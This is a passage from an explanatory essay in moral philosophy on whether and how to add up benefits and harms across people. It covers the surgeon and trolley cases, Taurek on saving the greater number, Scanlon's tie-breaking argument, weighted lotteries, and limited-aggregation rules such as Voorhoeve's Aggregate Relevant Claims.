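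Voorhoeve's own version of the rule also gives people stronger complaints if they are badly off, by applying a prioritarian function to each welfare level before subtracting. If that function is a logarithm, the largest complaints are about 1.39 for Q, 0.69 for S and 0.98 for R. So the rule picks S, which none of the formulas in the last section ranked first.

Whichever version we use, options that we don't choose can affect the verdict. In the simplest version, suppose we add an option U, which gives Ann nothing, Ben five points and Cal fourteen. Cal's complaint is now 13 against Q, 12 against S and 10 against R, while Ann's complaint against U is 16. The rule now selects R instead of Q, although what Q and R give each person hasn't changed.

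Bertil Tungodden pointed out that the rule's choices between pairs of options can also go in a circle. Suppose that three outcomes give three people weighted welfare of (8, 4, 4), (6, 6½, 5) and (4½, 7, 7). The rule picks the second outcome over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third. Voorhoeve replies that if losses matter, an outcome is relevantly different when it is compared with a different alternative, so the choices aren't inconsistent. This seems a good defence of the rule, but a welfarist can't use it, because each person's welfare in an outcome is the same whatever we compare the outcome with.

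Voorhoeve rejects the rule because of what it implies about a case in which 900 patients on a circular island have a disease. Each patient gets steadily worse until treatment stops the disease, and each day of waiting does equal harm, after weighting. A doctor can drive around the coast in one direction only. If she takes the first road, the patients wait 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 900 days. If she takes the second, the last patient waits only two days, but everybody else waits two days longer than on the first road. The last patient's complaint against the first road is 898 days, and nobody has a complaint of more than two days against the second. The rule therefore picks the second road, under which the shortest wait is two days instead of one, the next is three instead of two, and so on up to the longest, which is 901 instead of 900.

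The last patient could object that it doesn't help him that each place in the queue is better, because he won't get any of the other places. Voorhoeve replies that the places are a matter of luck and nobody has a claim to a particular one. Suppose a third road had the same list of waiting times as the first but moved the last patient to the front. The people Voorhoeve consulted disagreed about whether the doctor should take it. The original case is easier, because the second road also adds 900 days to the total wait.

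Minimising the sum of complaints would give the right answer on the island, but complaints would then make no difference to the ranking. With logarithms, the complaints of Ann, Ben and Cal add up to about 1.39 for Q, 1.27 for S and 0.98 for R, which gives the same ranking as adding logarithms of welfare. Each person's best level is the same whichever option we are judging, so minimising the total shortfall is equivalent to maximising the total.

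### The surgeon and the five patients

The rules so far don't take into account who causes a loss. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), which develops a problem from Philippa Foot, describes a surgeon with five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man comes in for a check-up, and his lungs, kidneys and heart would save all five, but he refuses to donate them. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon must not kill him.

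Giving extra weight to losses doesn't explain this verdict. Even if we count the young man's loss double, it is smaller than the five patients' combined gains, and a larger multiple would fail if his body could save enough people. The complaint rule doesn't protect him either, because if all six have equally good lives ahead of them, his complaint is no larger than each patient's.

Most people who agree with the verdict accept a constraint on doing harm. As *Consequentializing Constraints* explains, a constraint forbids an act of a certain type even when it would prevent two other people from each committing a comparable act. Thomson bases the constraint on the young man's right to life. She borrows Ronald Dworkin's metaphor that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that producing more welfare is not enough to justify infringing someone's right. The constraint doesn't apply to a surgeon who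 has to choose which patients to treat with a scarce drug, since he harms nobody.

According to Foot, a surgeon must not kill a young man and use his organs to save five patients, because killing one person is worse than letting five die. Thomson thinks this is too simple. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one. The bystander would be killing one instead of letting five die, but Thomson thinks this would be permissible. She also rejects the rule that we should kill as few people as possible. Suppose the five patients need organs because the surgeon poisoned them for their money, and he now regrets it. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, but she thinks he still must not kill the young man.

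Thomson proposed that a bystander may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people, as long as the means don't themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning a trolley infringes nobody's rights, whereas cutting someone open or pushing him off a footbridge does. She admitted that she was unsure why this exemption should exist, and in 2008 she decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all.

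Warren Quinn offered a deeper reason for the constraint against harming. If others may injure or kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose, he has no real say over his body, which seems to belong to the community instead of to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Howard-Snyder objected that we could give people some say in arbitrary ways, such as by protecting only the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard replied that harming someone intrudes on what is theirs, and that people don't really own their bodies and belongings without protection from such intrusions.

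That reply is most convincing when applied to people's bodies. If the constraint protected all of a person's income as strongly as their body, it would rule out taxing Ann to help Cal. The residents' homes are a harder case, because people have a strong claim to their homes, but many people would let a government force a sale for an important enough purpose.

Other philosophers deny that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who plans to do so, finds the boy already drowning, and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad. But Quinn thought the distinction concerns how hard an act is to justify, and two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify.

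Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, objects that constraints can make each of two actions wrong even though doing both is permissible. Suppose one action takes a point from Dan to give Eve three, and another takes a point from Eve to give Dan three. If the constraint covers harms of this kind, each action is wrong, but together they leave both people two points better off. A defender of constraints might answer that we should judge the actions together when the agent will do both.

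Another worry is that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm to somebody in the distant future, so a person who wants to avoid doing harm should do as little as possible. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that doing good lacks the special significance that doing harm has, so the equal chance of unforeseeable benefits does little to answer this worry (reported in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh responds by applying the stricter standard only to behaviour that raises somebody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand.

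### How consequentialists reply

Consequentialists can point out that people would soon stop visiting a hospital where surgeons killed visitors, and that a surgeon could never be sure the killing would stay secret. *What a way to go* says there are good utilitarian reasons for laws and norms against this kind of reasoning. These are strong reasons for real surgeons. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* assumes that the operation on the young man has no other relevant consequences, and most people still think killing him is wrong. They seem to object to what happens to him rather than to the effect on hospital attendance.

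Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best consequences, and a rule against killing patients would surely be one of them. This gives the right verdict even if one secret killing would do more good than harm. However, someone who cares about rules only for their consequences needs a reason to follow them when breaking them would have better consequences. If the rule makes an exception for such cases, it permits the killing. If it doesn't, the rule consequentialist has given up the idea that an act is right because of how its outcome compares with the alternatives. *What Makes Things Right* considers this reply to the surgeon case and rejects it.

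A third group of consequentialists lets the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. The surgeon can then rank his killing one person as worse than five people dying of disease. To cover the surgeon who poisoned his patients, the ranking must also make a killing he would commit now worse than five killings he has already set in motion. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, supporters of this approach argue that every plausible moral theory can take a consequentialist form. But building the constraint into the ranking seems to describe it without explaining it. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that such theories mimic constraints because they rely on the same feature that produces constraints in other theories. They also give up a single shared ranking, which is what we wanted when we asked whether Q or R is better.

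Kieran Setiya thinks a shared ranking can account for constraints, because bystanders should also prefer that the surgeon not kill. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) treats this as a convincing account of common sense, but Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that it fails to capture some features of constraints. Setiya's view also leads to an odd preference when killing one person would prevent five other killings. If we should want people not to act wrongly, and killing the one is wrong, then we should hope that the five killings take place. *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) raises the question of how five killings can be preferable to one.

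The remaining reply is to accept that the surgeon should operate, if the case is as described. *What a way to go* claims that this is fairly plain to common sense once we describe the case properly, and *What Makes Things Right* defends it by comparison with runaway trolleys. This is the most straightforward reply for a utilitarian, but the trolley comparison will not persuade anyone who agrees with Thomson that the surgeon and the bystander save people by importantly different means. *The Rights Objection* notes that most people would regard the killing as monstrous. Quinn's point also applies to this reply. If the surgeon may operate because five people would gain more than one would lose, the young man's refusal counts only through its effects on the total, such as his distress at being overruled.

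## Whether the larger group should be saved

In the surgeon case, five people can live only if somebody kills a sixth. We can test whether numbers matter in themselves by removing the killing and making everyone's loss equal. The philosopher John Taurek did this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), using a case from Philippa Foot. You own a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them needs all of it and the other five need a fifth each, so you can save either the one or the five. All six are strangers to you, and you have promised them nothing.

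If the lives at stake would be about equally good, the sum rule, prioritarian formulas and leximin all favour saving the five. Maximin treats the options as equally good because somebody dies either way. Most people think you should save the five, but Taurek thought you had no duty to.

### Taurek's argument

Suppose the drug belongs to David, the person who needs all of it. Taurek thinks David wrongs nobody by keeping it. If someone told David to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, Taurek imagines him asking, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if they die, and worse for David if he dies. Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, anyone else who owns the drug may save David too, since it can't be wrong to care about David's life as much as David does.

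In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questions Taurek's step from what people may do for themselves to what others may do for them. Taurek applies this step even to unequal losses. If a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, Taurek thinks a third party may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Parfit asks whether the third party's position differs in a way that matters. An obvious difference is that the man would lose his arm by saving the stranger, whereas the third party would lose nothing. Morality could limit how much people must give up and still require bystanders to consider how much each person stands to lose. Maximising consequentialists would reject the argument at an earlier step, because they think David should give up the drug.

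Taurek also denies that the five deaths add up to a larger loss. Each of the five would lose his life, and the deaths of the other four would not make that loss any greater for him. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five instead of one, because the five are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, so he compares David's loss with each of the others' separately and finds them equal. He would flip a coin, so that all six people have a 50% chance of being saved, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek says only that he would flip a coin, not that everyone must.

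In his reply to Parfit, published posthumously in 2021, Taurek compares losses with other properties that don't seem to add up across people. Wu develops the idea with sprinting in the undated draft *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*. Two people have a combined weight, but they don't seem to have a combined sprinting ability. Suppose they can run 100 metres in 19 and 20 seconds, and Usain Bolt can run it in nine. Bolt is much better than either, but it makes little sense to ask whether he is better than the two combined. Wu thinks the same is true of curiosity and funniness, which, like the importance of what happens to someone, depend in complicated ways on a person's point of view.

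These examples show that we can compare people in some respect without being able to add them up, but they are weaker evidence about rescues. Ten slow runners together can't run as fast as Bolt, but they can deliver ten letters while he delivers one. Similarly, it might be better for five people to survive than one, even if the five deaths don't combine into a single larger loss.

Taurek allows numbers to matter in some public decisions. He imagines a coast guard captain who can evacuate either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a few people at the south end. The captain may have a duty to go north if the islanders own the ship together and would have agreed to a policy of saving the larger group. If six islanders are equally likely to be the one stranded alone, this policy gives each about an 83% chance of rescue, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They can all prefer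 it without thinking that five deaths are worse than one. But if some people live permanently in the south, the policy gives them no chance of rescue, and Taurek thinks they could fairly object.

### The argument for best outcomes

Frances Kamm offered an argument for saving the larger group that doesn't seem to require adding anything up. Suppose a drug can save either Ann alone or both Ben and Cal. Each of them will have four points if they live and zero if they die.

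| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ann lives | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben lives | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben and Cal live | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The argument for best outcomes has three steps:

1. The first two outcomes are equally good, because Ann and Ben have merely swapped places.
2. The third outcome is better than the second, because Cal is better off and nobody is worse off.
3. So the third outcome is better than the first.

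The first step relies on symmetry between persons and the second on the strong Pareto principle. The third assumes that anything better than one of two equally good outcomes is also better than the other, just as anyone taller than one of two equally tall people is taller than both. We can add more survivors in the same way, so the argument also covers Taurek's case.

Some of Taurek's defenders reply that saving only Ben would be especially bad because Cal would be left to die for no reason. We can avoid this complication by supposing that nobody could have saved Cal in the second outcome. The argument compares outcomes, so the second one doesn't have to be available.

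A sceptic could deny the Pareto principle, but few want to. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, describes a typical sceptic who agrees that we should save two people instead of only one of them when this makes nobody worse off. Muñoz suggests that Taurek should deny the first step and treat Ann's survival and Ben's as incommensurable, like the careers in law and music, rather than equally good. The survival of Ben and Cal can then be better than Ben's alone without being better than Ann's.

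This sceptic is impartial in that she doesn't favour Ann or Ben. But she gives up the symmetry that economists build into social welfare functions, and her ranking has many of the same gaps as the Pareto principles. She also has to explain why no number of extra survivors would settle the choice, when a large enough difference in salary might settle even a choice between careers in law and music. Muñoz doubts that any argument from neutral premises can refute Taurek, although he finds Taurek's view "bordering on incredible".

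Otsuka argues that sceptics who compare losses one pair at a time have inconsistent preferences. Suppose four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and we have three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth person, each pill restores one limb. A sceptic who would rather restore two limbs to one person than one limb to another should prefer giving each pill to a different member of the group of three. So she should prefer giving the group three pills to giving it two, two to one, and one to none, with the fourth person getting the rest. But if the fourth person gets all three pills, he regains three limbs, and nobody in the group could regain more than two. A sceptic who refuses to add gains across people should therefore prefer giving him all the pills to giving the group all of them, so her preferences are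 circular.

Taurek can avoid this argument because he doesn't think we must always help the person with more to lose. However, *Don't Count on Taurek* presents a revised argument that his own view also leads to inconsistent choices.

### From equal losses to the sum rule

Symmetry and the strong Pareto principle together don't rank Q, S and R, so the argument for best outcomes doesn't either. We can see why by listing the levels from lowest to highest, ignoring who has them.

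| Option | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| S | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| R | 4 | 5 | 6 |

We could rank one option above another only if it were at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. But in each pair of options, the one with the higher lowest level has the lower highest level. Two rules that satisfy all the argument's premises give opposite rankings. Leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, ranks the options R, S, Q, while leximax, which compares the best-off people first, ranks them Q, S, R.

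Gustafsson (2021) gets a complete ranking by adding one premise in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*. Suppose that moving from one outcome to another would give each person exactly the same gain or loss as moving between a second pair of outcomes. The premise is that if the outcomes in one pair are equally good, so are the outcomes in the other. We can use it to show that Q is better than R, writing the levels in the order Ann, Ben, Cal:

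1. By symmetry, (1, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 1) are equally good. Moving from the first to the second gives Ann three points and takes three from Cal.
2. Moving from R, which is (6, 5, 4), to (9, 5, 1) also gives Ann three points and takes three from Cal. By the new premise, these two outcomes are equally good as well.
3. Q, which is (16, 5, 1), is better than (9, 5, 1), because Ann gains seven points and nobody loses.
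4. So Q is better than R.

Gustafsson proves that premises of this kind give the same ranking as the sum rule for any fixed, finite population of at least two people. None of the premises involves comparing one person's welfare with the combined welfare of several others. So a utilitarian could defend every verdict about Q, S and R without appealing to total welfare.

Most of the controversy is about the new premise. Moving from R to (9, 5, 1) transfers three points from Cal to Ann, who was already better off, so the Pigou-Dalton principle implies that the move makes things worse. Gustafsson acknowledges that egalitarians may reject the premise and claims only that it doesn't involve aggregation.

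Wu doubts even that, because we can replace addition with repeated subtraction. We can find out whether an atlas weighs more than a backpack, a cat and a dog together by subtracting the weights of the backpack and the cat from that of the atlas and comparing the remainder with the dog's weight. Whether or not Gustafsson's premises count as aggregation, his proof shows that anyone who prefers R must reject at least one of them. Most egalitarians and prioritarians will reject the premise about gains and losses.

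### Breaking a tie

Thomas Scanlon's theory has particular difficulty explaining why we should save the larger group. He lets people object to a principle only on their own behalf, so Ben can't complain that he and Cal are two people and Ann is only one. If we save Ann, we can tell Ben that she had as much to lose as he did, and then say the same to Cal.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon tried to solve this problem by arguing that a member of the larger group could object to a principle that lets us ignore numbers (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). If only Ann and Ben were in danger, we could save either. If we may still save either side when Cal is in danger too, we are deciding as if he weren't there. Scanlon thinks we must let Cal's life break the tie in order to give it the same significance as the others'.

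Otsuka objected in 2000 that this argument relies on aggregation after all. Cal's claim is no stronger than Ann's, so by itself it only produces another tie. It favours saving Ben and Cal only if we consider it together with Ben's claim, which means comparing one person with two.

One reply is that we can match claims without adding them. Steuwer points out in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* that we can find out which of two sets is larger without counting, by pairing off their members. Someone who can't count could discover this way that a room has more guests than chairs. If we pair Ann with Ben, Cal is left over and his claim breaks the tie. Pairing avoids using a total, but it doesn't explain why we can't use Ann's claim again to answer Cal's. Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, also concludes that the tie-breaking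 arguments fail.

Muñoz challenges the idea that equality requires tie-breaking. He compares saving the larger group to majority rule, and Taurek's view to a unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if everyone prefers it. Both rules treat voters equally, because the result doesn't depend on who holds which preference. Majority rule also lets a single voter break a tie. Under the unanimity rule, a vote of fifty to one is a deadlock and remains one if one of the fifty changes sides, but every voter has the same veto. Parfit wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz thinks this inference needs a further premise about how each person counts.

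### Weighted lotteries

Even if Cal's presence must make a difference, it need not settle whom we save. We could hold a lottery in which each group's chance is proportional to its size. With only Ann and Ben in danger, each has a 50% chance. Adding Cal to Ben's group raises Ben's chance to two-thirds and lowers Ann's to one-third. Zhang and Steuwer accept that this is a problem for Scanlon's argument. This lottery also gives everyone some chance of rescue, which is part of what makes Taurek's coin toss attractive.

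| Procedure in the drug case | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Zhang's main objection to lotteries is that once we know there is more reason to choose one option, we should choose it. If we could save either one person's life or another's arm, it would be absurd to hold a lottery, even one that heavily favoured the life. This is convincing if we already agree that there is more reason to save the five. A supporter of lotteries may deny that, or say that fairness is a separate reason to give everyone a chance. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks that numbers count but a coin toss may still be right when the groups contain 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 people, because tossing the coin may have more moral value than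 saving one more life. A welfarist can't count fairness in this way, since using a lottery doesn't make an outcome with fewer survivors any better.

### Recent attempts to count without adding

Zhang gives Ben a different complaint. If you save Ann, you treat her life as important enough to give up two others for it. Ben's life is equally important, so you should be even more willing to give up one life, Ann's, to save his. By refusing, you value his life less than hers. Cal can make the same complaint. If the larger group has a million members, the complaint is much stronger, because you are giving up a million lives for Ann but won't give up one for Ben.

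The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked who is wronged if we save the smaller group, and Zhang can answer that every member of the larger group is. But he assumes that two lives are worth more than one, which Taurek denies. Zhang accepts that outcomes can have a total value but denies that the total alone determines what is right. His argument may therefore help followers of Scanlon who already think that five deaths are worse than one, whereas consequentialists who think so already have a reason to save the five.

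In *Numbers without aggregation*, Henning starts from the idea that people whose lives are at stake have a claim to a say in the decision. He holds that rescuers should generally defer to the majority, without giving the majority's interests a greater combined weight.

Wu tries to avoid totals. He argues that other theories of this kind have trouble when benefits are slightly unequal. For example, it seems better to give Ann $1,000 than to give Cal $900, but better still to give Ben and Cal $900 each. Scanlon's argument doesn't explain this, since Ann's claim is stronger than Cal's and there is no tie for Ben to break. If we call $900 and $1,000 roughly equal to create a tie, we lose the reason to prefer Ann when only Cal is competing with her.

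Wu's solution has three parts. First, the importance of what happens to different people can't be added together. Second, we can appeal to one person's interests to justify a choice to one other person, but not to several. Third, we should choose the option that makes the strongest remaining complaint as weak as possible. If we give Ann the money, we can use her interests to answer Ben or Cal but not both, so one of them still has a complaint about losing $900. If we help Ben and Cal, we can use Ben's interests to answer most of Ann's complaint, which leaves her with a much weaker one.

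The same reasoning applies to a council that can build a playground near one child or near two others who would each benefit just as much. The council should build near the two, because it can then answer the one child's complaint by pointing to either of them. If it built near the one, it couldn't answer the complaints of both the others.

The theory gives a different kind of verdict when a stagehand collapses just before an opera and needs immediate help. Helping her would delay the show and leave almost everyone in the audience with an unanswered but very weak complaint. If the show starts on time instead, she has a strong complaint that no single audience member's interest in avoiding the delay does much to answer. So we should help her, however large the audience is.

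Wu's rule against using one person's interests twice gives a reason for the pairing that Steuwer describes. Wu defends the rule by saying that if each person counts for one, nobody can count for many. But Taurek could reply that if Ann has as much to lose as Cal, she still does after we have told Ben that she has as much to lose as he does.

The theory can also be oddly insensitive to numbers. Wu leaves the strength of complaints to intuition, but suppose we measure them in dollars and let one person's interests reduce another's complaint by the amount at stake. Two people who would get $501 each then have priority over Ann, who would get $1,000, because helping them leaves her with a complaint of $499, while helping her leaves one of them with a complaint of $501. If each would get only $499, Ann has priority, even over a million of them.

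## Many small benefits against one great loss

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon describes an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injuries won't get worse if we wait, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching.

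On the sum rule, if an hour of shocks is a million times as bad for Jones as the interruption is for each viewer, we should let the shocks continue if there are more than a million viewers. Prioritarian formulas raise that number, but a large enough audience would still outweigh the harm to Jones.

Scanlon doesn't conclude that we should always help whoever has the most to lose. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, compares two choices. In the first, we can save either one person from death or a larger number from paralysis. In the second, the larger group faces only a mild headache. Many people, including a good share of survey respondents, think that enough cases of paralysis outweigh the death but that no number of headaches does.

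People who accept both judgments need some form of limited aggregation, the view that weaker claims may be added against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Scanlon calls a smaller harm "relevant" to a larger one if it is serious enough for the number of people on each side to matter. Paralysis is relevant to death, but a headache isn't. Wu's theory without totals can also support both judgments, but most philosophers who want to keep both have looked for a rule that adds some claims and ignores others.

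### From one death to ten billion headaches

People who think we should always add up harms across people have a simple argument against any limit on doing so. Suppose we list harms in order, from death through quadriplegia, paraplegia and the loss of an arm down to a mild headache, with only a small gap between each harm and the next. It seems better to save ten people from any harm on the list than to save one person from the harm just above it. So it is better to save ten people from quadriplegia than one from death, and better still to save a hundred from paraplegia. After ten steps, the argument concludes that it is better to prevent ten billion mild headaches than one death.

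If betterness is transitive, meaning that whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z, then preventing ten billion headaches is better than preventing one death. Someone who thinks the gaps between the harms are too large can add more harms to the list, or require a thousand people at each step instead of ten, and the final number of headaches will be larger but still finite.

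Anyone who accepts transitivity and rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one step. They might say that the badness of many minor harms has a ceiling, so that each extra headache adds less than the one before and the total never reaches the badness of a death. Steuwer objects to extending such ceilings to serious harms. If a million people already have a severe disability, one more case would add almost nothing to the total. We might have to save a million people from the disability and one person from a headache, rather than a million and one people from the disability.

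The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts that preventing enough headaches can outweigh saving a life. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he argued that we already accept deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives, but most people don't think it is wrong to allow faster driving, which saves each driver only a little time. If avoiding many short delays can outweigh preventing some deaths, it is hard to see why avoiding many headaches can't.

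One reply is that each driver may benefit overall from fast roads, which save time on thousands of journeys and add only a tiny risk of death, whereas the person who dies in the headache case gets nothing in return. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but fast roads also kill children who never drive, and the philosopher Joe Horton has used such everyday risks to argue separately against limited aggregation.

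### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin gives a more radical answer in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). He accepts that a larger number of slightly smaller harms can be worse at each step, but denies that the headaches are worse than the death. In a passage that Tomlin quotes, he says virtually everyone agrees that fifty cases of quadriplegia would be worse than almost any number of minor nosebleeds or short headaches. Temkin concludes that "better than, all things considered" may not be transitive, because different considerations matter for different comparisons. The numbers matter when we compare neighbouring harms on the list, but not when we compare its two ends.

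This would be very awkward for a consequentialist. Suppose we could bring about any one of the outcomes on the list. Preventing the headaches would be worse than preventing the death, and every other outcome would be worse than the one after it. Each option would therefore have a better alternative, so if the right act is the one with the best outcome, none of our options would be right.

Tomlin points out that Scanlon and several others avoid this result because they limit aggregation only in judging whom we ought to save, not in judging which outcome is better. He thinks that "ought to be chosen over" need not be transitive, even for a utilitarian. Suppose we have a prize to give to A, B or C. Everybody else would be happiest if A won and least happy if C won. But C would be so miserable about losing to A that it is better to choose C when only those two are competing. A utilitarian should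 then choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The ranking of outcomes is still consistent, because C's misery occurs only when C loses to A. In the case of the death and the headaches, though, nobody's welfare changes in this way, so a consequentialist can't explain the circle by a difference in the outcomes.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed in *The Tyranny of Non-Aggregation versus the Tyranny of Aggregation in Social Choices* (2010) that even very modest limits on aggregation are hard to combine with transitivity. Their condition of minimal non-aggregation requires that, in at least some cases, tiny gains to well-off people can't outweigh a large loss to someone badly off, however many people gain. Minimal aggregation requires that a tiny loss to someone badly off not always take priority over much larger gains to others. Given some mild further assumptions, no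 transitive ranking of outcomes can satisfy both conditions.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that giving a tenth of a point each to people who have 100 points can never outweigh Cal's fall from four points to one, however many people gain. Suppose also that it is worth taking a thousandth of a point from Cal to give ten of those people a tenth of a point each. If we do this 3,000 times, with ten new people each time, Cal loses three points and 30,000 people gain a tenth of a point each. If every step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the whole change is an improvement, which contradicts the first assumption.

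To keep transitivity, we have to give up one of the two judgments. We could say that enough tiny gains justify Cal's loss, as the sum rule implies. Or we could say that, at some step on the way down, a thousandth of a point for Cal outweighs a hundred times as much for each of ten other people, as leximin implies. The second answer is probably harder to accept than it first looks, since it would be the same if there were ten million other people instead of ten.

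### Adding only the relevant claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, offers the best-known rule for deciding when to add. He calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims, and it works as follows:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help. Two people's claims compete if we can't satisfy both.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from our help, and the worse off they would be without it.
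3. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
4. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

So we add up the cases of paralysis and compare the total with the death, but we ignore the headaches and save the life.

The rule needs a way to tell which claims are strong enough. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) bases the test on when a person may put his own interests before a stranger's. Suppose you will become paraplegic unless you use your own medicine, and a stranger will die without it. Voorhoeve thinks you may use it yourself, though giving it to the stranger would be admirable. If you would only get a headache, he thinks you must give it to the stranger. He infers that preventing paraplegia is relevant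 when someone else's life is at stake, and that preventing a headache isn't.

Voorhoeve presents this as a compromise between adding claims and comparing them one pair at a time, as Nagel proposed. When people facing paraplegia compete with a dying person, we can sympathise with each person's wish to come first, so we feel a conflict and may settle it by how many people are on each side. When people facing headaches compete with a dying person, everyone who cares about others as much as morality requires would agree that the dying person should come first. Steuwer accepts this test and adds that a person with a headache has no complaint if we don't cure it, because she wouldn't have been allowed to cure it herself if that meant someone would die.

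We can apply the test to the road. If a commuter could save ten minutes a day by pressing a button that destroyed a stranger's home, most of us would say it would be wrong to press it. In that case, the commuters' claims are irrelevant, so no number of commuters would justify the road.

John Halstead objects that the test is ad hoc, since we could modify the two approaches in countless ways to fit our judgments about cases. Voorhoeve replies that the cases give us some reason to accept the principle, and that the principle in turn explains the cases in terms of a distinction that matters independently.

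That is a fair reply to Halstead, but not every consequentialist can use the explanation. Under maximising consequentialism, you may not save yourself from paraplegia if a stranger would die as a result and his death would be worse. By Voorhoeve's test, paraplegia and every other smaller harm would then be irrelevant to death, so none of them could be added together to outweigh it. A maximising consequentialist who wants the rule would have to defend it another way.

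### When a third option changes the verdict

Voorhoeve's critics have also objected that his rule can make a choice between two options depend on a third one that we won't choose. Suppose the loss of a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. Suppose also that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia. If we can prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers, we should save the fingers. But if saving one person from death is a third option, the fingers become irrelevant and we should prevent the paraplegia.

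Someone who follows the rule may therefore have to find out whether he can save the dying person, even though he knows he won't save her either way. It is also strange that respect for the dying person should lead us to help the people facing paraplegia, since helping them does her no good.

Voorhoeve compares this with an ordinary promise. Suppose you have a spare room, and the government is asking people to take in asylum seekers. You may decline because you like living alone. Then an old friend whom you had promised to put up asks to stay. You may not refuse him just to keep your privacy, but you may give the room to an asylum seeker instead. So whether you may leave the room empty depends on whether your friend has asked for it, even if he wouldn't get it.

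The example shows that such patterns aren't always absurd, but there the agent's own sacrifice explains the pattern. You had no duty to take in an asylum seeker because you would lose your privacy, and once you have to give up your privacy anyway, you might as well do more good. In the choice between the fingers and the paraplegia, the rescuer makes no similar sacrifice, so Voorhoeve has to say that the dying person's claim by itself makes it disrespectful to save the fingers.

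*Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) gives a case where this seems wrong. We can save one person from death, 1,000 people from serious injury, or 999 people from serious injury and a million people from headaches. Assume that a headache is relevant to a serious injury but not to a death, that a thousand headaches outweigh one injury, and that a hundred injuries outweigh one death. The third option beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison, and it beats saving the dying person even if we ignore the headaches. But Voorhoeve's rule, as Mann interprets it, ignores the headaches throughout, so we should choose the second option. We would then prevent one more injury instead of a million headaches, because of a person whom we are going to let die anyway.

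Mann also asks how strong a person's claim is when more than two things could happen to them. Suppose we can save Xavier's life, cure a million people's headaches, or let Xavier and the million all die. Compared with the third option, curing the headaches also saves a million lives. If we measure claims from the worst that could happen to each person, those million people have very strong, relevant claims to the cure, and we should let Xavier die. But nobody who would save him in the ordinary headache case would change their mind because they could also let everyone die.

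Mann thinks the remedy is to judge relevance separately for each pair of options. A headache then gives us no reason to prefer the third option to saving a life, but it still gives us a reason to prefer the third option to the second. This gives the right answer when one option beats all the others. When the preferences form a circle, as with the death, the paraplegia and the fingers, we still need some way to choose. Privitera (2017) also argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problems these circles create.

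### Groups with different claims

Further problems arise even with only two options if people on the same side have different amounts at stake. Tomlin noticed that "strongest competing claim" could then mean either the strongest claim on the other side or the strongest claim on either side. He argues that neither reading gives acceptable results.

Suppose a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one, and a severe one is relevant to death, but a mild one isn't relevant to death. Let a death count for 85 units, a severe impairment for 9 and a mild one for 1.

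On one reading, we compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side. If group A is one dying person and group B is ten people with severe impairments, B wins by 90 to 85. If we then add ten people with mild impairments to each group, those in A count because the strongest claim against them is a severe impairment, but those in B don't because they are competing with a dying person. A now wins by 95 to 90, even though we added the same claims to both sides.

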